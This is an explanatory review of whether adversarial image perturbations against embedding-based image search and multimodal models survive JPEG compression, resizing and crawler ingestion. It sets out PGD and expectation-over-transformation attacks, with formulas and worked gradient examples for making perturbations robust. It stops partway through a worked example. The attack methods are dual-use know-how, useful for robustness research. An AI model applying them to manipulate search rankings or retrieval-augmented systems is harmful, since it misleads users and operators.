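# Whether adversarial images survive compression, resizing and web ingestion

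## How an image reaches a search index and how survival is measured

An adversarial image is a picture with small, calculated changes to its pixel values, made so that a machine-learning model misreads it while people see little or no difference. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first demonstrating this in 2013 on neural networks that classify photographs. Image search now uses related networks to select pictures that match a query, so the same kind of change can move a picture up or down the search results.

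Images are usually altered before they reach a search index. Websites compress and shrink uploads, crawlers often shrink them again, and the search model accepts only a small image of fixed size. Some researchers argue that this chain of steps, called the ingestion pipeline, removes the attacker's change. Others respond that an attacker who expects the processing can compute a change that withstands it. In separate work, researchers build images that look harmless until resizing turns them into something else. Part of the disagreement arises because papers use the word "survive" for quite different fractions.

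### Search by embedding

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image. The best-known one is the image half of CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP also has a text encoder, which turns text into an embedding. A batch of N true pairs gives N × N possible pairings of an image with a text. Training raises the similarity of the embeddings in the N true pairings and lowers it in the N² − N false ones, until a photo of a washing machine and the words "a washing machine" have embeddings that are close together.

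"Close" here means a high cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Some papers use straight-line distance instead. For embeddings scaled to length one, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos(a,b), so both measures give the same ranking.

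*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) describes how the search works. The operator encodes every image in the collection, called the gallery, as an embedding ahead of time. When a user sends a text or image query, the system encodes it, ranks all the gallery images by the cosine similarity of their embeddings to the query's, and returns the top k.

In ImageBind, an encoder that handles images, text, sound and other inputs, Zhang and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.311 between images and their own correct captions, and 0.014 between a random image and texts in general. An attacker therefore does not need a similarity near 1, because an image that scores above 0.311 will usually outrank the genuine matches.

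### The perturbation and how an attacker computes it

The adversarial perturbation is the difference between the altered pixel values and the original ones. A perturbation budget limits how much any single value can change. Image files usually store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so researchers write the budget as a fraction of 255. Under a budget of 8/255, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used budgets of at most 16/255 in their main experiments, reasoning that people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all.

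The usual way to find a perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as a near-universal test of a network, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. Against a search system it goes like this:

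1. Pick a target embedding c, for instance that of the query for which the image should rank, and start from the original image or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel value the direction of change that would raise the similarity to c.
3. Move every value a small fixed step α in that direction.
4. Pull back any value that has left the budget or the valid pixel range, and return to step 2.

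With f for the encoder, x for the original image and ε for the budget, one round is

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x_t}\cos(f(x_t),\,c)\big)$$

An older and cruder method, the fast gradient sign method, spends the whole budget in a single step.

Step 2 requires the encoder's parameters, so the basic attack is white-box. Zhang and colleagues consider this realistic because many systems use public encoders such as CLIP. An attacker without the parameters can compute the perturbation on another model and hope that it transfers. The attack is also non-adaptive, because none of the four steps accounts for compression or resizing. The attacker assumes that the encoder will receive exactly the pixels they computed.

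Mądry and colleagues also found that PGD can produce many different perturbations of nearly the same strength. On small-image classifiers, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the resulting perturbations were clearly different, often at almost right angles to one another. An attacker could therefore, at least in principle, search among similarly strong perturbations for one that survives processing.

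The attack on search is very strong when the image is not processed first. Zhang and colleagues set c to the average embedding of 100 sample queries and ran 1,000 rounds of PGD at 16/255. With ImageBind, one such image ranked first for about 21,000 of 25,000 test captions, most of them unrelated to it. In the same gallery, the ordinary image that ranked first most often did so for 102 captions. The perturbed image's average similarity to the captions was 0.392, higher than the 0.311 typical of a correct image.

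### Planted images and altered queries

*Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two attacks by which image the attacker can change. In a candidate attack, the attacker perturbs a gallery image to raise or lower its rank for chosen queries. The paper's example is a seller who wants their product photo to appear higher or a competitor's lower. In a query attack, the attacker perturbs the image that a user submits as a query. The paper's example is a malicious advertising company that intercepts the query photo in transit and alters it to promote certain products.

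A planted image has to survive all the processing between upload and indexing, possibly on several companies' machines, and the attacker learns whether it did only by searching for the image later. A query image instead goes through the search service's upload step and the encoder's preprocessing, and the results come back at once.

That quick answer helps the attacker. *QAIR* (2021) sent altered query images to Bing Visual Search, used the returned results to improve them, and reports a 98% success rate after 33 queries on average. The results already reflected whatever Bing did to the upload, so the method could adjust to that processing without modeling it. Someone who plants an image and waits for a crawler gets no such feedback, so success with query images against a live service is weak evidence about planted ones. *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* (2018) also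 reports success with query images, against Google Images, and the same limitation applies.

### From upload to index entry

Suppose a seller perturbs a product photo of 1600 by 1200 pixels so that it will rank for a rival brand's name. The first loss comes at export. PGD works with fractional pixel values, and saving the file rounds them to whole numbers. A PNG file then keeps those numbers exactly. A JPEG file does not, even at quality 100. (JPEG quality is a setting from 1 to 100 that controls how coarsely the format rounds fine detail, with more loss at lower settings.)

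The seller uploads the file, and the platform makes its own copies, commonly at a new size and JPEG quality, with settings that differ between services. *Three-in-One* (2024), which perturbs photos of faces to defeat face retrieval on social networks, simulates this processing with JPEG compression at quality 60, resizing by a ratio of 3/2, and a mild blur. It uses a simulation because real uploads take time and a service may flag repeated uploading and downloading as abnormal.

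Next a crawler downloads one of the platform's copies, which may be the large version or a thumbnail, and decodes it into pixels. The open-source downloader *img2dataset*, described on its PyPI page, is one example of how this step can work. It builds image collections for machine learning, and it fetched the 5.8 billion images of the LAION-5B dataset in a week on ten machines. By default it fits each picture into a square of 256 by 256 pixels, fills the rest with white, and saves the result as JPEG at quality 95. If the platform kept the seller's photo at full size, the photo shrinks to 256 by 192 pixels, with a white band of 32 pixels above and below. The default shrinking method averages over areas, so each new pixel blends about 39 old ones. The operator can choose to crop instead, or can switch off resizing and re-encoding.

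OpenCLIP, an open implementation of CLIP, preprocesses each image before encoding it. By default, according to its *image preprocessing* page, it resizes the shorter edge to 224 pixels by bicubic interpolation, crops the image to the central 224 by 224 square and rescales the colour values. The crawler's copy is already square, so it loses nothing to the crop. If the full-size photo went straight to the encoder, it would be resized to about 299 by 224, and the crop would remove about 37 columns from each side, a quarter of the picture. SigLIP, another family of encoders, squashes the whole picture into the square instead. The same upload can therefore reach an encoder as several different grids of pixels, and the attacker may not know which.

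The encoder turns that grid into an embedding, and the index stores the embedding with a link to the picture. After that, only the stored embedding affects the ranking, so a planted perturbation succeeds or fails when the image is indexed, and the result stands until the operator encodes the collection again. Not every image goes through every step. A marketplace that indexes its own uploads doesn't need a crawler, and some experiments apply only one round of JPEG compression.

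### Counting the survivors

Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate, the most careful of the early measures. They designed it for a classifier, and it compares three versions of each image: the clean original, the adversarial version, and the adversarial version after processing.

$$d = \frac{\text{images with clean right, adversarial wrong, processed adversarial right}}{\text{images with clean right, adversarial wrong}}$$

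The denominator counts only images that, before any processing, the classifier labeled correctly without the perturbation and incorrectly with it. The rate d is the share of these images that the classifier labels correctly after processing.

A simpler measure is the attack success rate after processing, which is the share of all tested images that fool the classifier once they have been processed. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) calculates the success rate before and after images pass through a social network. If N₁ of N perturbed images fool the classifier before and N₂ fool it after, the two rates are N₁/N and N₂/N. Other papers report the survival rate, which is the share of images that still fool the classifier after processing among those that fooled it before.

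A hypothetical example shows how much these measures can differ. An attacker perturbs 100 photos to make each rank in the first ten results for a particular query. Ten of them would rank there without any perturbation, and they do so both before and after processing. Of the other 90, the attack works on 70 before processing, and 42 of those still rank in the first ten afterward. The attack initially fails on the remaining 20, but 4 of them happen to enter the first ten after compression shifts their embeddings.

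| Measure | Count | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success before processing, all images | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Attack success after processing, all images | 56 of 100 | 56% |
| Attack success after processing, images that did not already rank | 46 of 90 | 51% |
| Retention among earlier successes | 52 of 80 | 65% |
| Destruction rate | 28 of 70 | 40% destroyed, 60% surviving |
| Success after processing divided by success before | 56 / 80 | 70% |

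Both 51% and 70% are accurate figures for the attack's success. The destruction rate is the better measure of whether processing removes the perturbation's effect, because only it excludes both the images that succeeded by chance and those that would have ranked without the perturbation. For a shopper who wants to know how often a manipulated photo will turn up, the relevant figure is 56%.

Real data show the same spread. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone and classified the photos. For the fast one-step attack at 16/255, the classifier was right on 36.3% of the adversarial images before printing and 36.4% of the photos, while the destruction rate was 12.5%. Accuracy barely changed because photography made the classifier right on some images and wrong on about as many others. Photography also lowered accuracy on clean images from 85.3%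 to 79.8%. For an iterative attack aimed at the least likely class, 40% of the photos remained misclassified, but the strict survival rate was just under 28%.

The choice of images also affects measured survival. Kurakin and colleagues repeated each test on images whose attacks had succeeded with high confidence in digital form. Destruction fell to 5.1% for the fast attack at 16/255, but rose from 72.2% to 87.5% for the least-likely-class attack. They suspect that iterative methods reach high confidence through delicate adjustments between pixels, which photography then ruins. A retention figure from hand-picked successes may therefore be too high or too low.

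Some measures use the classifier's confidence instead of counting successes. Dziugaite and colleagues averaged the probability that a classifier gave to its original top label across all images in a large validation set, and also reported plain accuracy. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) counts an adversarial image as having "survived" JPEG if it lost less than 0.05 of confidence. By that rule, an image whose wrong label drops from 0.95 to 0.85 confidence has not survived, even though the classifier still mislabels it.

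All of these figures also need a control in which unattacked images go through the same processing. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that compression and blur lowered its detectors' performance even without an attack, so it compares distorted fakes with distorted real images. The control matters more for query attacks, because *QAIR* measures success by how much the set of top k results changes, and compressing an unattacked query photo might also change that set.

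Measuring survival in search also requires choosing how high an image must rank. The hit rate at k is the share of queries for which the attacker's image appears among the first k results. When the queries were images, the ImageBind attack of Zhang and colleagues had a hit rate of 5.5% at k = 1 and 87.7% at k = 10. Because the hit rate is a share of queries, it can show that an image has partly survived processing. If a planted image ranked first for 21,000 of 25,000 captions before processing and 10,000 after, its hit rate at 1 would fall from 84% to 40%, but a count of images that still rank first for at least one caption would show no loss.

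In systems that fetch images as evidence for a language model, an attack succeeds only if the search returns the image and the image then misleads the model. *FAIRP* (2026) measured retrieval and overall success separately, using 100 queries on which its attack had already succeeded. After JPEG compression at quality 85, the search still returned the planted image among the first three results for 98 of the queries, and the whole attack still worked for 93. Because the test included only earlier successes, these figures don't show how often a new attack would succeed.

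*GapAttack* (2026) likewise separates the stability of the embedding from success at the final task, which is making a captioning model produce the attacker's text. After JPEG compression at quality 75, its best setting succeeded on 35.0% of attempts, against 31.0% for the best setting of a simpler attack. Averaged over all five settings, its success rate was 23.2%, against 23.4% for the simpler attack.

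## The view that ordinary processing removes the perturbation

An adversarial perturbation depends on exact pixel values, most of which change when web services compress and shrink an image. This processing mainly removes detail that people barely notice, and perturbations are designed to be barely noticeable. If the removed detail includes enough of the perturbation, ordinary processing makes most adversarial images ineffective before a search system encodes them, so no separate defense is needed.

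### What JPEG does to a small change

JPEG software starts by converting red, green and blue into one brightness value and two colour values. Brightness is 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B. The conversion itself loses very little, but it separates the perturbation into changes in brightness, which JPEG keeps fairly well, and changes in colour, which it keeps badly. If an attacker raises a pixel's red by 8 and lowers its green by 4, brightness stays almost the same, and nearly all of the change is in the colour values.

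Most JPEG software then performs chroma subsampling, which stores colour at half the resolution in each direction, so one colour value covers a square of 2 by 2 pixels. Averaging the four pixels halves the strength of colour changes that vary independently from pixel to pixel.

The software next cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from the block's flat average to a fine checkerboard. Each pattern has a coefficient that gives its strength. The transform by itself removes nothing, since, as *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) points out, it preserves the total size of its input, but it does change how the perturbation is spread out. A perturbation that moves every red, green and blue value up or down by 8 at random changes each of the 64 brightness coefficients by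 about 5, while a uniform shift of 8 across the block changes only the average's coefficient, by 64.

The main loss comes in the last two steps, division and rounding. JPEG has a quantization table with one step size Q for each pattern (u, v), and the software stores

$$\hat F_{u,v} = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{F_{u,v}}{Q_{u,v}}\right)$$

where F is the coefficient. A program that opens the file multiplies the stored whole number by Q again. At quality 85 the standard brightness table has a step of 5 for the block average and 30 for the finest pattern. A coefficient change of 6, about what a scattered perturbation at 8/255 produces, fares very differently in the two places:

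| | Block average, step 5 | Finest pattern, step 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Original coefficient | 200 | 4 |
| With the perturbation | 206 | 10 |
| Stored numbers | 40 and 41 | 0 and 0 |
| Coefficients on reopening | 200 and 205 | 0 and 0 |
| Change that remains | 5 | 0 |

Rounding doesn't always help the defender. If the original fine coefficient had been 12, the perturbed one would have been 18, and the file would have recorded a change of 30 instead of 6. This is uncommon in photographs because most fine-pattern coefficients lie near 0, and a change of 6 cannot move them past the rounding boundary at 15.

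JPEG loses more detail in the colour values than in brightness. In the standard colour table at quality 85, 51 of the 64 quantization steps are 30, and after subsampling each colour block covers 16 by 16 pixels of the picture. One experiment suggests, however, that this rough handling of colour is not a large part of JPEG's protective effect. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) applied the same quantization table to images in brightness-and-colour form and in red, green and blue. Working directly in red, green and blue protected slightly less well with steps below 20, but with larger steps it had nearly twice the defensive effect and kept accuracy on benign images higher.

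This processing is useful because perturbations mostly lie outside the coarse patterns that make up the photograph. *Adversarial Defense by Suppressing High-frequency Components* (2019) computed PGD perturbations for 5,000 images, then added up the energy of each image and perturbation from the lowest frequency outward. The photographs had most of their energy at low frequencies, while the perturbations had theirs spread almost evenly. Removing the high frequencies therefore removes much more of the perturbation than of the picture, which weakens the attack without having to detect it.

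How much of the perturbation compression removes depends on the setting. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (Fardin, Alam and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of signal that survives in each frequency band. At quality 50, 56.5% of the high-frequency energy survived, compared with at least 95% in the lowest bands. The test used only four images, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, quality 50 is harsher than most web compression, and it weakened the signal rather than removing it, even in the high frequencies, where JPEG does the most damage.

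### Resizing and cropping

Shrinking an image replaces groups of pixels with their averages. If the changes to n pixels are independent, averaging reduces their typical size by a factor of √n, because increases and decreases partly cancel. Shrinking fourfold in each direction averages blocks of 4 by 4, or 16 pixels, so independent noise falls to a quarter of its strength, from ±8 to about ±2. A change of 8 that is constant over the block stays at 8, and a regular checkerboard of +8 and −8 averages to zero.

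The crawler blends about 39 pixels of the seller's photo into each thumbnail pixel, which reduces independent noise of ±8 to about ±1.3. Saving the thumbnail then rounds the result to whole numbers. If the seller had perturbed the large file pixel by pixel without accounting for the shrinking, very little of the perturbation would remain.

Real perturbations lie between independent noise and flat patches. Many experimenters also avoid heavy shrinking by perturbing an image that is already at the network's input size, so a later pipeline resamples it only slightly. Even slight resampling can weaken the attack. *FAIRP* took images whose retrieval attack had succeeded for 100 queries, reduced them to 90% of their size and enlarged them again. The search still returned the planted image in the top three for 79 queries, and the whole attack still worked for 74. After a mild blur instead, those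 counts were 97 and 95.

*FAIRP* attributes the larger loss to interpolation, which computes new pixels by blending neighboring ones. That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The paper's cropping test trimmed 3% from the borders and then also enlarged the image by interpolation, yet 98 queries still returned the image.

Cropping removes the part of the perturbation in the trimmed margin. It also shifts the rest, which can matter more. One common version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, divides its input of 224 by 224 pixels into 49 patches of 32 by 32 and multiplies the pixels of every patch by the same learned weights. An attacker who computed the perturbation for one alignment has matched particular pixel changes to particular weights. Trimming three columns from the left shifts each change to a weight three places away.

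The damage from a shift depends on how fine the pattern is. If columns alternate between brighter and darker, a shift of one pixel puts every bright column where a dark one was, so the pattern pushes in the opposite direction. After the same shift, a smooth wave 64 pixels long still has a correlation of 0.995 with its unshifted version. Photographs consist largely of smooth structure, and encoders are trained on pictures with objects in all positions, so the embedding of a clean image moves little when the image is shifted.

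Cropping also affects the next JPEG compression. Saving a JPEG again at the same quality, with its blocks in the same place, loses little because its coefficients are already whole multiples of the quantisation steps. Cropping by three columns moves the block edges, so the coefficients are no longer multiples and the software rounds them again. Cropping by 16 columns keeps the alignment, while cropping by eight keeps it for brightness but shifts the subsampled colour blocks by half a block.

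Multiplying these losses together along the pipeline overstates the total loss. JPEG compression, shrinking and small shifts all damage fine patterns most, so whatever survives one of them is mostly coarse and more likely than average to survive the next.

### Early results with classifiers

Dziugaite and colleagues tested the idea on the full ImageNet validation set with the OverFeat classifier. They first shrank and cropped each image to the classifier's input size, then added a one-step perturbation and compressed the result at JPEG quality 75. The classifier was right on 58% of the clean images.

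| Budget | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after JPEG | Share of the lost accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

Rounding accounts for much of this pattern. At quality 75, every step size in the standard brightness table is 5 or more. A scattered perturbation of 1/255 changes a typical coefficient by less than 1, so rounding usually removes it. At 10/255 the typical change is around 7, which is enough to survive rounding in the coarser patterns, where the step sizes are between 5 and 8. The confidence figures show less recovery than the accuracies. At 10/255, the average probability that the classifier gave to its original label was 0.04 both before and after compression.

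A control experiment in the same paper shows that JPEG's benefit comes from the arrangement of its pixel changes, not merely their size. Dziugaite and colleagues recorded the changes JPEG had made to each adversarial image, shuffled their positions at random, and added the shuffled changes to the adversarial image. With adversarial perturbations of 1/255, accuracy was 7%, compared with 23% without any treatment.

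They hypothesized that a network trained on JPEG files works reliably only on images that look like JPEG output. A perturbation would move an image outside that set, and compression would move it back. They suggested testing this by examining the DCT of adversarial images. The 2019 frequency measurements come close to that test and fit a partial version of the hypothesis, since JPEG discards only part of a perturbation spread evenly across frequencies.

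Kurakin and colleagues compared several kinds of processing on 1,000 images, with perturbations of 16/255 against the Inception v3 classifier. Changing brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the one-step and basic iterative attacks, and fewer than 20% of the iterative attacks aimed at the least likely class. That makes sense, because adding the same amount to every pixel leaves the differences between pixels intact. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed many more, up to 80–90% for the iterative methods, but no treatment destroyed every attack.

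The iterative results matter most for image search. An attacker who plants an image wants it to match a particular query, so they need many small steps toward a chosen target, much like the least-likely-class attack. That attack was the most fragile of the three, while Dziugaite and colleagues used the one-step attack, which was the most robust. Their JPEG experiment may well understate how much compression weakens a targeted attack.

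Smaller budgets, which make perturbations less visible, also made attacks more fragile in the print-and-photograph test. For the one-step attack, the destruction rate was 12.5% at 16/255, 33.3% at 8/255, 46.7% at 4/255 and 61.1% at 2/255.

### Compression strength and file format

If JPEG works by discarding fine detail, a format that can discard more should work better. Aydemir, Temizel and Temizel tested this in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) with JPEG 2000, a later format that applies wavelets to the whole picture instead of dividing it into 8-by-8 blocks. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures and measured how often Inception v3 classified them correctly.

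JPEG 2000 clearly outperformed JPEG when both formats were set to the smallest file their tools could produce. Against the basic iterative attack at 15/255, accuracy was 1.6% without compression, 22.9% with JPEG and 51.1% with JPEG 2000. But the JPEG 2000 files were about 5 kilobytes and the JPEG files 9 to 11.5, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the amount of compression. The authors also matched the two formats by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures in decibels how close a copy is to the uncompressed image (higher is closer). With that matching, JPEG 2000 did better in nine of sixteen comparisons, JPEG did better in six, and one was a tie.

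JPEG compression did little here against the iterative attack until it disturbed the picture about as much as the attack had. At 31 decibels, the mildest setting, it raised accuracy from 1.6% to only 3.1%, while at 25 decibels accuracy reached 45.2%. These settings correspond to typical pixel errors of about 7 and 14 levels out of 255, and the attack was allowed 15. Stronger compression can also lower accuracy. For the one-step attack at 5/255, accuracy was 49.9% at 25 decibels but 37.9% at 23, because JPEG was also removing detail the classifier needed.

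In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, Hurtik and Sochor (2026) extended the comparison to newer formats. They perturbed face photos, compressed them to 1,024 or 512 bytes, and ran them through four face-recognition networks that the attacker had never seen. One attack, which used CLIP to compute the perturbation, lowered a face's similarity to its clean version from 1 to 0.76 at a budget of 0.06 (about 15/255).

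After both the clean and the attacked photo were compressed, the gap between their similarities to the clean reference measured how much of the attack's effect remained. At 1,024 bytes, the gap was 0.021 with JPEG 2000, 0.099 with JPEG and 0.151 with WebP, a newer format now common on websites. At 512 bytes, the gaps were about zero, 0.009 and 0.085, respectively.

JPEG 2000 removed the most perturbation in nearly every test, but it was also the worst of the standard formats for recognizing clean faces at 1,024 bytes. Its equal error rate, the error at the setting where false matches and false rejections are equally common, was 3.23% for one network, against 0.09% for WebP. Hurtik and Sochor call removing the perturbation and preserving recognition "two ends of the same quantization dial". A compression network they trained to preserve identity left even more of the perturbation than WebP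 did in most tests.

Files of a kilobyte are far smaller than ordinary web images, so these gaps don't carry over directly. The ordering still suggests that compression will become a weaker accidental defense as websites move from JPEG to formats that keep more detail per byte, because those formats are likely to keep more of the perturbation too.

### Newer evidence from generators and embeddings

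Some of the best recent evidence comes from people who perturb images to protect their own work. Textual inversion teaches an image generator a new object or style from a few pictures by training a single new word embedding. Artists who don't want their work copied can add perturbations, called poisons, that disrupt this training. Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, examined how JPEG compression at quality 25 affects six such poisons.

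Before compression, a histogram of the pixel changes had two peaks, one toward each end of the allowed range of ±16/256, as one would expect, since pushing nearly every value to the limit helps the optimization. After compression, the histogram had a single bell-shaped peak at or near zero for all six poisons. Styborski and colleagues conclude that random compression errors replaced the optimized signal.

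The histogram doesn't fully support that conclusion. Averaging neighboring values that are each near +16 or −16 also gives a bell shape, and a histogram doesn't show where in the picture the changes are. A weaker, coarser copy of the poison could still be in the image.

The training results give this view some support. Styborski and colleagues scored how closely the generated pictures resembled the true object. The score was 0.46 with clean training images and averaged 0.21 with poisoned ones. JPEG compression raised the average to 0.37, recovering about two thirds of the loss. One of the six poisons steers an image's encoding toward that of an unrelated picture, which makes it the closest to an attack on search. For that poison, compression raised the score from 0.10 to 0.33.

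Quality 25 is also severe. Its quantization steps are more than six times as large as those at quality 85, and few platforms would show users the result. But in this task it barely lowered the score on clean images, which was 0.45 after compression, so an operator could use it on a private copy made only for the encoder.

*PDA* (2026) reports a similar partial recovery for models that answer questions about images. JPEG compression raised accuracy on attacked images from 0.25 to 0.51 on the ImageNet-D benchmark and from 0.45 to 0.68 on VQA-v2. Adding the paper's own text-based defense raised accuracy further, to 0.61 and 0.77, so JPEG alone had not corrected all the recoverable errors.

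*GapAttack* provides the most direct evidence for search, because it measures the embeddings themselves. The experiment used 100 images, the ImageBind encoder and a generous budget of 32/255. Two attacks moved each image's embedding to a similarity of 0.7 with the text of a wrong label. The simpler attack only raised that similarity. The other, GapAttack proper, also kept the embedding near the region that ordinary image embeddings occupy. The experimenters then processed each image and compared its new embedding with its own embedding from before the processing:

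| Processing | Clean image | GapAttack | Simpler attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Left-right flip | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Colour changes | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Slight rotation, shift, scaling and shear | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Change of perspective | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Blur | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

JPEG compression hardly moves clean embeddings in any row, but attacked embeddings lose about half their similarity to where the attacker put them, even at four times the common perturbation budget of 8/255.

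The flip is perhaps the most informative row. Mirroring an image keeps the same frequencies at the same strength, so it doesn't filter out the perturbation, yet the attacked embeddings fell to 0.44 or lower. Position alone must account for the drop. This supports the argument about cropping and patches, and it means that frequency is only part of the reason attacks are fragile.

A planted image could still keep its place in search results after JPEG compression reduces its similarity to the attacked embedding to 0.50. If the new part of the embedding has no relation to the target text, the image's similarity to that text would be roughly 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Zhang and colleagues found that genuine images average 0.311 with their own captions in ImageBind, so an image at 0.35 might still outrank many of them. The same calculation for blur gives 0.21 for GapAttack and 0.13 for the simpler attack,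 which would usually be too low. These are estimates from averages, and the experiment did not measure search ranks after processing.

The experiment did measure captioning after JPEG, and the results were similar. Before compression, GapAttack succeeded in 45.4% of attempts on average and the simpler attack in 39.4%. After compression, both succeeded in about 23%. JPEG at an ordinary web setting therefore removed between two fifths and half of the successes, but the remaining rate is high enough for an attacker with many images to plant.

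### Attacks that ignored the processing

Almost all of this evidence comes from attacks that did not account for later processing of the images. Kurakin and colleagues state that they made no particular effort to help their perturbations survive. The *GapAttack* experiment did not adapt either of its attacks to the processing. Hurtik and Sochor leave attackers who know the compression format to future work. The perturbations in these studies were fragile because they were not optimized to survive processing.

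Some perturbations could survive ordinary processing, because JPEG keeps coarse patterns, shrinking keeps changes that are constant over a block, and small shifts barely alter smooth waves. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) confirms that perturbations against ordinarily trained networks contain more high-frequency energy than natural images do, but argues that removing high frequencies still doesn't make a network robust. It concludes that nobody should expect JPEG to stop worst-case perturbations.

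*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) tested perturbations confined to chosen DCT frequencies. The leading ImageNet defenses in its tests were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as networks with no defense.

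## The view that attackers can optimise through the processing

On this view, everyday processing stops only attackers who don't account for it. An attacker can try to get a perturbation through compression by confining it to low frequencies, but they have to guess in advance which patterns will survive and still move the embedding. Including the processing in the attack works better. Ordinary PGD follows the gradient of the image's similarity to the target. An adaptive attacker shrinks and compresses the image first, measures the result's similarity to the target, and follows the gradient of that similarity.

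Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. By that standard, experiments with attacks that weren't designed to survive compression can't show that compression protects an index, however many perturbations it removed.

### Averaging over many versions of the image

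The usual tool is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. The attacker first chooses a distribution T of transformations that the image might undergo, such as resizing by a random factor and then JPEG at a random quality. The attack maximizes the average score over that distribution. For a search system, with δ for the perturbation and t for one transformation, the objective is

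$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\cos(f(t(x+\delta)),\,c)\big]$$

The original version attacked a classifier, so it maximized the log-probability of a chosen class instead of a cosine. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for the visible difference between the adversarial image and the original, measured after both had gone through the same transformation. They used this penalty instead of a hard limit on each pixel value.

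Nobody can compute the average over every possible transformation, so the attack estimates it by sampling. One round goes like this:

1. Draw k transformations at random from T.
2. Apply each one to the current image, encode the result, and work backward through the encoder and the transformation to get a gradient for the original pixels.
3. Average the k gradients.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step with the averaged gradient, then start again with new draws.

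Averaging gradients over random draws of the processing is valid because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. The averaging also explains why the method finds durable perturbations. Resizing is linear, so it can be written as a matrix A. If g is the gradient of the score at the resized image, adding a little of some pattern u to the original changes the score in proportion to g · (Au). When shrinking erases the pattern, Au is zero and that draw adds nothing to the average. When the pattern survives but lines up with different encoder weights each time, the product is positive for some draws and negative for others, and the average is close to zero. A pattern gets a large average only if it survives most of the draws and pushes the embedding the same way in most of them. The attacker doesn't need a theory of frequencies or patch alignment, because the average already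 includes both effects.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues tested this on the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, with a random target class for each. Their distribution of transformations combined scaling by 0.9 to 1.4, rotation by up to 22.5 degrees, shifts, brightness changes and noise, but did not include JPEG compression. They then put each finished image through 1,000 new random transformations. On average, the classifier chose the target class in 96.4% of them, against 0.01% for the original images. This is the attack's success rate over all images and transformations, not a survival rate.

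The same team 3D-printed a turtle optimized to be classified as a rifle, and it was in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different viewpoints. A baseball optimized to be classified as an espresso succeeded in 59 of 100. The team modeled the printer and camera only roughly, so the distribution of transformations doesn't need to match reality exactly. But EOT gives no guarantee for transformations outside that distribution. An attacker who doesn't know a platform's settings may have to estimate them, for example with a network trained to imitate the platform, as in *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)*.

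### A worked example with two sizes

One crawler might shrink a row of six grey pixels to half its length by averaging them in pairs, while another might shrink it to a third by averaging them in threes. The attacker doesn't know which crawler will fetch the image.

Suppose that at half size, raising each of the three new pixels by one level changes the similarity score by +6, −4 and +2 points. At one-third size, the two new pixels change it by +3 and −9 points per level. Each original pixel makes up half of a new pixel in the first case and a third of one in the second, so the gradients for the original pixels are:

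| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half size | +3 | +3 | −2 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| One-third size | +1 | +1 | +1 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Average | +2 | +2 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −1 | −1 |

With a budget of 8 levels, the attacker moves every pixel up or down by 8, following the sign of the gradient. The result depends on which row of the table they follow:

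| Gradient followed | Direction of the six changes | Gain at half size | Gain at one-third size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half size only | + + − − + + | 96 | −16 |
| One-third size only | + + + − − − | 32 | 96 |
| Average | + + − − − − | 64 | 80 |

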